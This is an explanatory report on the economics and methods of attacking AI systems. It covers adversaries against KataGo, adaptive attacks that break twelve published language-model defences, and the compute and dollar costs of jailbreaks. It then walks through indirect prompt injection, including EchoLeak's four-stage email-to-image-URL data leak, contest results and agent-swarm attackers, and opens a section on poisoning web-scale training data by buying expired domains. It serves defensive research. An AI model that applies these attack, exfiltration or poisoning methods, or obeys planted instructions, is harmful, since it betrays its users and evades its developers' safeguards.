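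| Victim | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Extra training, GPU-days | Total, GPU-days | Total as share of victim's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 4,476 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 3,671 | 9% |
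| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 5,114 | 7,337 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 409 | 2,632 | 467% |

Training KataGo on positions from known attacks nearly stopped those attacks, but new versions still worked. The attack on the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days of extra training. After KataGo's developer added examples of it to the training data, the attack's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network. But another 293 GPU-days of training, or 0.7% of the computing power used to train the May 2024 network, produced a new version that won 75% of games.

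The computing power an attack will need is hard to predict. Wang and colleagues had guessed from the trend in their results that winning 90% of games against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days, but the later attack on a newer network progressed much faster. Tseng and colleagues think their previous adversary had been slowed by a training curriculum that was too long and by settling on one narrow form of the attack. The original cyclic adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. An attacker who gave up before then would have greatly overestimated KataGo's security.

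One attack used no ring. It led KataGo's December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. The attack took about 1,700 GPU-days of extra training. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. Over nine rounds, training KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A defender using this method needs enough computing power for both, because it has to find the attacks before it can train against them. The resulting program also lost 66% of its games against the original KataGo at equal search, so the training had weakened its ordinary play.

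The final adversary in this series still won 59% of games, but it had trained against every intermediate version of the defended program, whereas an outsider would normally see only the finished one. The team also trained two adversaries against the final version alone. They won 81% and 91% of games when the program used 512 visits per move, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and their progress had stalled. The defence therefore helped against outsiders when the program searched heavily, though a longer or luckier training run might have overcome it.

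The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested this might explain KataGo's trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without new training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, where the program plays at about the level of the best humans. The 467% in the table is high because the victim had received only 563 GPU-days of training, so it doesn't mean this network was especially hard to attack.

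Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result by mixing the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and had the original cyclic adversary play on. It beat a purely convolutional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's defences had also looked good until somebody trained a new adversary against them.

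More recent research on other agents suggests that the method of attack affects both how much an attacker must adapt and how much computing power it takes to find a weakness. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers that learn to alter an agent's observations, each trained with different settings. The settings that worked best against one defence were rarely the best against another, so an attacker may have to search for new settings each time the defence changes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing power. It searches for situations that an agent handles badly, and it does not train an adversary. To use such a weakness in a real game, an attacker would still have to steer the game into that situation.

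The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. A larger and stronger series of networks began that month, but the researchers left it out because it would have required changes to their software. KataGo's developers have continued training networks since then. Beating a 2026 network could therefore take well over or well under 293 GPU-days, and finding out would require training a new adversary against it.

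## Breaking language-model defences by adapting to them

Defences for language models, like those for KataGo, have often failed once attackers adapted to them. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and add protection against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model. In a prompt injection, text from someone else makes the model act against its user's interests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

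### Why the order of moves matters

Designers often test a defence on a fixed list of attacks that worked against earlier models, or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. Either way, the designer can study the attacks while building the defence. After publication, an attacker can study the finished defence before choosing an attack.

Write S(a, d) for the success rate of attack a against defence d. The attacker wants S to be high and the defender wants it to be low. For any collection of attacks and defences,

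max over a of [min over d of S(a, d)] ≤ min over d of [max over a of S(a, d)]

Whoever moves second can choose the best response to what the other side has committed to, so an attacker never does worse by moving second and often does much better. Suppose there are two ways to word a forbidden request, and the defender can use one of two filters, each of which blocks one wording. If the attacker chooses first, the defender picks the matching filter and the attack always fails. If the defender chooses first, the attacker uses the wording that filter misses and always succeeds. A published defence faces this second case, but a test on a fixed list of attacks measures the first.

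A company that runs its own model can patch it after each new attack. Its security then depends on how much work each new attack takes compared with each repair. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not set out to measure the work an attack requires.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues describe three levels of access, much like those for image classifiers: white-box access, black-box access with scores, and black-box access to only the finished text. A language model's scores are its probabilities for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one.

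All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose something better. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the parameters to estimate which token changes would help. This is less reliable for text than for images, because tokens can't change by tiny amounts and one new word can have unpredictable effects.
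- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model proposes attacks and trains on the scores they receive. For each target it had 32 sessions of five attempts, and the researchers gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. The limit was 800 queries per target.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

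The table gives the highest success rate the researchers reported for an automated attack on each defence. Where they tested several underlying models, it uses the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests differed between defences, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker defence.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 99% |
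| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 94% |
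| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input makes a model forget a secret key | Over 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different request and compares its actions | 95% |

(For Data Sentinel, the figure is the hijacked model's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence. The MELON figure comes from a Llama model.)

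The defences trained on known attacks failed much as early defences for image classifiers had. For image classifiers, only training against new attacks optimised during training gave meaningful protection. Keeping a defence secret also helped less than its designers had hoped. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

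The underlying model often affected the attack's success more than the defence did. The search succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases with no added defence, and in 47% to 81% of cases with one. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would raise these rates, but did not test this. They also gave the search more feedback than an outsider would normally get, including the confidence score of any classifier screening the text.

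The study's query counts give some idea of the effort an attack takes, although it wasn't designed to measure this. When the search succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of 13 queries. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised that to 14, and the classifiers raised it to between 21 and 46. PIGuard, the most resistant, also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The medians exclude every target that the search failed to break, so they understate the typical effort.

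The researchers left out defences in which an agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside text. The attack would certainly have failed against them in most of the chosen tasks, because the planted text could not change which actions the agent took. Such defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can decide what to do. The study therefore shows that many popular defences fail, but not that every possible defence does.

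### People against programs

The contest suggested that people were still better than programs at breaking language models in 2025, although simple programs are far better than people at breaking image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%.

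This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination and the search ran only once. The gap between the search and individual contestants was much smaller. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. Contestants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions, although nobody told them which defence was in place.

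Most contest entries still failed. Against MELON, for example, at most 2.4% of entries succeeded on any model. A defence that stops nearly all attempts can still fail against a crowd, because the crowd needs only one success, which others can then copy.

### Counting the computing

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary chips can break it in a day. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) consider the attacker's budget. On this view, a defence that can be broken could still deter attacks by making them expensive enough. Both positions can be right, since a day of computing might put off someone who is only curious, but not a criminal group that expects to earn millions.

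To compare attacks, Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Running a language model once takes about

2 · N · L

FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. They apply this to three attacks, each of which can take up to ten steps. The cheapest wraps the request in a randomly chosen fixed template. Another has a language model rewrite the request after each refusal. The third uses gradients to adjust a short string of tokens added to the request. One step of each costs:

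templates: 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J

attacking model: the same, plus 2·N_A·L_A

gradients: (128 + 3)·2·N_M·L_opt + 2·N_M·L_gen + 2·N_J·L_J

M is the target model, A is the attacking model, and J is the judge, another language model that classifies the target's answer as harmful or not. L_gen is the length of the target's answer, and L_J and L_A are the lengths of text that the judge and the attacking model process. In the gradient attack, the target processes 128 candidate texts of length L_opt, and the 3 accounts for the compute used to calculate the gradient.

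A target with 7 billion parameters uses 2 × 7 billion × 250 operations to generate an answer of 250 tokens. That is 3.5 TFLOPs, where one TFLOP is a trillion operations. If L_opt is 100 tokens, the gradient attack adds 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or about 183 TFLOPs. One gradient step therefore requires as much computation from the target as about 53 ordinary answers.

A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average FLOPs used per request. The researchers calculate both values for each limit on the number of steps. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests use less compute. The average FLOPs at which the curve reaches 50% is a single number for comparing models. The table shows these numbers for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly released model.

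| Attack | TFLOPs to reach 50%, 0.5 billion parameters | TFLOPs to reach 50%, 7 billion parameters | Success within ten steps, small model | Success within ten steps, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Attacking model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that greater size protects a model well against gradient attacks, which needed 20 times as much compute on the larger model, but poorly against template attacks, which needed 2.8 times as much. The success rates support this conclusion, since they fell by 26 percentage points for the gradient attack and by only five for the template attack. The compute ratios are weaker evidence because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so every run takes 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. That could account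 for most of the 20-fold increase.

The judge distorts the template figures in the other direction, because it has 8 billion parameters whatever the size of the target. A 250-token answer from the small model takes only 0.25 TFLOPs, so most of the 8.2 TFLOPs must come from the judge. A person who can tell whether an answer is useful doesn't need a judge, and without one the compute for the template attack would have risen much more steeply with the target's size.

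The published compute totals also don't fit the text lengths given in the paper. At the stated average of about 2,000 tokens, the judge alone would use 32 TFLOPs per step, more than the 22.8 reported for the whole template attack on the larger model. The totals are therefore more useful for rough comparisons than as measures of the compute actually used. All three attacks were quick. Ten gradient steps on each of 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request.

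### How training changes the cost

Later training sometimes made models easier to attack. The researchers tested copies of Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, that its developers had released after each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learned from example answers, templates succeeded within ten steps on 50% of requests. After two further stages, which trained the model on preferences and then on tasks with checkable answers, the templates succeeded on 90%. The compute needed to reach 50% success fell from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs.

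Training aimed specifically at safety had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. It raised the compute an attacking model needed to reach 50% from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. But the gradient attack, which had never reached 50% against the original model, did so against the safety-trained version at 189 TFLOPs. The safety training used attacks written in natural language, so it probably didn't include the odd strings of tokens that the gradient attack produces. The compute needed for a template attack on the safety-trained model varied about fivefold between types of harmful request.

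An attacker without the target's parameters can run the gradient attack on a surrogate. In the paper's test, strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of one set of requests to Qwen3-8B and 6% of another. (One passage names a Tulu model as the surrogate, but the results, table and appendix name Qwen2.5.) Running more steps on the surrogate soon stopped helping, so more computing power wouldn't have made up for not having the target's parameters.

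All of these models are small by current standards, none of the attacks was adapted to a particular defence, and ten steps is a short attack. The judge also made mistakes, in one example counting an attack as successful when the model had only explained how to share open-source software. FLOPs also don't measure human effort, which is often the main resource needed to attack a commercial model.

### The price of breaking deployed models

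Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attack leading models, often in partnership with the developers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests, for every system they tested. The time they needed varied widely. For one system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

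Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of the UK AI Security Institute's attack team put the effort needed to jailbreak a model at five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said openly released models were about 15 times easier to break, because anyone who has the parameters can remove the protections. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the Institute attributes most of the rest to how much work developers put into their safeguards.

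In 2026 the Institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test. A novice would need far longer than these specialists.

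Anthropic reported a much higher figure for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. In January 2026 it said testers had spent 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on a new version and had found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an attack succeeded only if it got answers to all eight test questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would give. The hours aren't directly comparable with the Institute's seven, partly because they come from many testers of varying skill.

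A month later, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described automated attacks that produced universal jailbreaks of two defences. The attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers cost about $330 and took about 660,000 queries. The attack on the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $210 and took about 800,000 queries. People had previously spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system and had fully succeeded only once.

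The dollar figures leave out most of what the attack required. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with help from the UK AI Security Institute. For the OpenAI attack, the Institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of the 800,000 queries had been flagged and the provider had closed each account after 100 flags, an ordinary attacker would have needed 4,000 accounts. The Institute therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately. Both companies have since added protections against this specific attack.

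Bounties are another clue to the price of a jailbreak. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that could get GPT-5.5 to answer five questions about biological dangers, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A bounty shows what a company will pay for a jailbreak, which may be more or less than it costs to find one. It also attracts only people who would rather report a jailbreak than use or sell it.

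### AI as the attacker's labour

Much of this work can now be automated. The British team uses a program that automatically sends a model thousands of questions, The New York Times reported. In the 12-defence study, language models proposed, rewrote and graded the attacks. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new kind of attack among those that succeeded. The program's advantage was that it could try known tricks quickly, learn from each failure and keep trying.

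An attacking model doesn't have to be especially powerful, but a small one doesn't always beat a list of known attack templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues used an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. Against the version of Tulu 3 trained on preferences, it succeeded on 75% of requests, compared with 67% for templates, but it needed about twice as much computing to reach 50%. Against the earlier, more resistant version, it succeeded on 42% of requests, compared with 50% for templates.

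Developers do the same work on a much larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, roughly 40 times the computing used for the cyclic attack on KataGo. For its next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the testing. This figure covers running the model under attack but not the attacking models. OpenAI says that its newer attackers, including one called GPT-Red, find more with the same computing, so the smaller number doesn't necessarily mean weaker testing.

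An outsider wouldn't need to match this spending, because they need only one serious weakness, while a developer has to look for all of them. But a developer has better access. OpenAI's attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find. They found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four private firms then tested the safeguards with more feedback than ordinary users get. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable.

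OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red's attacks, which is closer to the training that worked for image classifiers than training on a fixed list of attacks. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries would have fallen from 98% to 19%, though an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

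Some of the other evidence for Astra's defences comes from attacks that predate the model. Gray Swan, a security company, tested it on 1,810 attacks collected in contests earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results show progress against known attacks, but an attacker who adapts to Astra is likely to succeed more often than attacks devised before its defences were built. OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that adjusted their approach during a conversation and had played no part in its training. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did, which is stronger evidence that its protection extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

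## Attacking AI agents through the pages and emails they read

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes text where somebody else's AI agent will read it, such as in an email or a product review, and the agent may follow it as though its user had given the instruction. The attacker doesn't need an account, doesn't have to send any queries, and doesn't have to know which model the agent runs on. Jailbreaking a chatbot, by contrast, requires at least an account, and the attacker's queries leave a record that the provider can study.

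### How text becomes access

Planted text works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) compares this weakness to SQL injection, an older attack where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, but language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to rank their instructions above text from a web page, but this only gives the model a preference, and instructions and data still arrive mixed together.

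The attacker needs only resource control, which is often free and legitimate. Anyone can send an email, and a seller can edit their own listing.

The harm an attack can cause depends on the agent's access and capabilities. An agent can leak its user's secrets if it has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" that Willison (2025) warns of in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out.

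Other harms don't need all three. Rijo describes StakeBench, a set of 3,168 attack trials on two web agents, in which indirect injection succeeded between 42% and 68% of the time. In one test, researchers changed only a product's image, and the agent's rate of choosing that product rose from 10% to 77%. No private data had to leave the system. A shopper might get a decent product and notice nothing, but a rival seller would lose the sale.

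### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak is a well-documented example of the full trifecta. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their organisation's files. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal data. They told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

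The attack had four stages:

1. The attacker emails an employee.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions in the email and puts private information into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's software contacts that address, which delivers the information to the attacker's server.

The attack that Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* required control of one email and one server, but no login. The email also had to get past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections and a filter that removed links. Willison had seen similar attacks on a dozen products, but in those the user had to click a link before the data was sent out, and EchoLeak needed no click. Rijo explains that attackers usually avoid the need for a click by using images, because the program displaying an answer fetches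 any images in it automatically, and an image's address can carry data.

The employee still had to ask Copilot something that brought up the email, even though the attack is called "zero-click". Aim Labs described ways to make this more likely, such as sending a long email on many topics or several emails that matched likely questions.

EchoLeak could have exposed anything in Copilot's context to an outsider, and its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Copilot's default settings left users exposed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News reported in *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

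### Two public contests

The best evidence of how often such attacks work comes from contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and contestants tried to make it break a rule. They could talk to the agent directly or plant text in the data it read. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

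| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of sessions, and a session could include several messages, which is probably why they are well above the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded. Contestants chose their own route, and the two routes covered different mixes of scenarios, so planted text may be less than five times as effective as direct attack in a like-for-like test. The gap for prohibited actions, though, is hard to explain by these differences alone.

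The organisers then collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One attack per scenario was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario were enough to break nearly all of them for most models. An attacker who has a collection like this therefore has a large advantage over one who must write attacks from scratch.

Gray Swan's next contest, in late 2025, which CAISI also reported on, allowed only indirect attacks. To count, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer to the user. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates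 per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those rates understate how often the agents did what the attacker wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also met the other conditions for a successful attack. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which faced about 12,000 attempts, failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios.

The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect. Entrants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while someone emailing a stranger's assistant has neither piece of information.

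### Success rates in late 2026

Newer models resist most of the attacks that people wrote for these contests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed 0.1% of the time on a single attempt against Gray Swan's benchmark of recorded attacks, and almost never after 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the model. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 18% of the time on a single attempt. Gray Swan has kept the test current by repeating its indirect-injection contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

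Despite this, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind concluded in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the problem was not close to solved. They built 100 new scenarios in which an agent does a task for its user, such as booking a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of what the last tool returns and tries to make the agent call an unrelated tool, such as one that records a patient's vital signs, with exactly the right details.

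The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in eight pairs. Each could test 20 texts, see how the target responded, and share notes and promising attempts with the others. The table shows how many scenarios they broke when all 16 ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Broken within 150 queries | Broken within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
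| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Success depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Within 150 queries, attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 27% of scenarios against a copy of their own model, while those running on Argon broke 66%. No weaker attacker broke more than about 3% of scenarios against Argon. An unchanged model that looks secure today may therefore look much less secure when a better attacker becomes available.

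These figures don't estimate how often real attacks succeed, because the unwanted actions were harmless, so a model couldn't refuse them for being dangerous, and the researchers had switched off Google's protections around its models. They ran a smaller test with those protections on, using malicious tasks from an older benchmark. Attackers running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. In the main test, the same attacking model had succeeded against the same target in 89% of scenarios within 150 queries. The tasks, protections and query limits all differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the protections.

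OpenAI's figures also suggest that planted text remains harder to resist than a direct attack. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in the company's tests.

### Choosing a victim and a moment

An attacker outside the laboratory needs several things to go right:

chance of success = P(read) × P(obeyed, if read) × P(takes effect, if obeyed)

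The contests mostly measured the second factor, since the agent always read the planted text. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of coming up in an assistant's search, the assistant follows it 10% of the time when it does, and half of the resulting leaks get past the filters. The attack then works 1.5% of the time. Rewriting the email to match more questions could double that rate without making the model more likely to follow the email once it reads it.

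**Targeted and opportunistic attacks.** A targeted attacker can find out whom to write to and guess what they will ask their assistant. An opportunistic attacker plants one text and waits for agents to read it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. If 100,000 agents visited such a page, 1% of them could make payments, and one in a thousand of those obeyed, the attacker would receive one payment. That may be enough, because the page costs almost nothing to maintain.

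The opportunist also needs text that works on many models and tasks. In the late-2025 contest, one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant model they can get.

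**Planting text in advance or responding to an event.** A planted page can stay in place for months, but the attacker doesn't know what the agent will be doing when it reads the page, or whether the developer will have replaced the model by then. Someone who replies to an open support ticket, or comments on code that an agent is about to review, knows roughly what the task is. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's advantage as an attacker came partly from making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, which is much easier when the attacker knows the task. The victim still decides when the agent reads the text, whereas attackers of game-playing agents could time their attacks based on what the agent was seeing.

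**Number of attempts.** An attacker who sends several emails gives the assistant more chances to find one and follow its instructions, but also gives the recipient and the mail filter more to notice. Resending the same text can also help, because a language model's answers vary. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, many failed the second time, though at least half worked.

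Attackers who plant instructions in a page or email often can't see whether they worked. If the goal is to steal data, the attacker knows the attack succeeded when the data arrives. If nothing arrives, the attacker can't tell whether the agent never read the text, ignored it or was stopped by a filter. Sabotage may give no feedback even when it succeeds, so an attacker whose email was meant to make an assistant hide a message might never learn whether it did.

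Kurakin and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much feedback helps an attacker. Attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 39% of scenarios against the same model when they could read the target's reasoning and 27% when they couldn't. Reusing earlier successes helped more. Attackers running on Argon, starting with no list of known tricks, broke 65% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash. They broke 95% when they could add each success to a list and use it on later scenarios.

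An attacker can recover much of this by rehearsing. Anyone can download an open model, and a customer of the same product can send emails to their own assistant. The attacker may therefore make hundreds of queries in preparation without ever querying the victim's assistant. Rehearsal can't reproduce the victim's mailbox, settings or questions, and no published test covered here measures how much that hinders the attacker. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026, which suggests they think the effort worthwhile.

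### Limiting what the agent may do

Training and filters lower the chance that an agent obeys planted text, but the defences in the previous section mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. Some defences do little even against attacks that haven't been adapted to them. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's own task. Spotlighting reduced their success rate from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

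Developers can instead assume that an agent will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limit what it can do when that happens. An assistant that reads outside email but can't contact outside addresses can't send secrets to a stranger. A developer can also have a model with no tools read the untrusted text and pass on only a date or a price. Another option, which suits only some tasks, is to make the agent settle its plan before it reads anything. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both recommend protections of this sort alongside better training. The case for them is strong because a limit enforced by ordinary software doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, so it should hold against a better attacker too.

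It does depend on the limit having no gaps. Copilot already had a filter for links, and EchoLeak got around it.

Limits also make agents less useful. People want an assistant that can read a customer's email, look up the order and reply, which combines all three parts of the trifecta. The developer can have the agent ask the user to approve each risky step, but a user who gets 50 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Dziemian and colleagues consider agents' activity logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so checking afterwards is no easier.

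Some harmful actions are also part of the agent's normal job. An assistant that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, so the attack on the contract message would not violate its permissions. A developer might exempt that action from approval because the user can undo it with one click, but the user would first have to know the message was there.

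## Getting poisoned data into web-scale training sets

Poisoned text in a training set can affect every copy of the resulting model, whereas text planted for an AI agent affects only the agents that read it. In hundreds of papers on poisoning, researchers assumed that the attacker could already alter part of the training data and studied the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get poisoned data into a training set.

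They found two ways to poison very large datasets, one for each form in which people share them. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take too much storage or raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion images that would fill several hundred terabytes, and each user downloads them from the original websites. Others are snapshots, full copies of a site's text at a particular time.

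### Buying expired domains

When a website owner stops renewing a domain name, anyone can buy it and choose what its old image addresses return. People who later download a dataset that lists those addresses get the new owner's pictures instead of the harmless ones the dataset's compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker needs only the published list of addresses and enough money to buy some expired domains. They don't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, as long as they keep renewing the domains.

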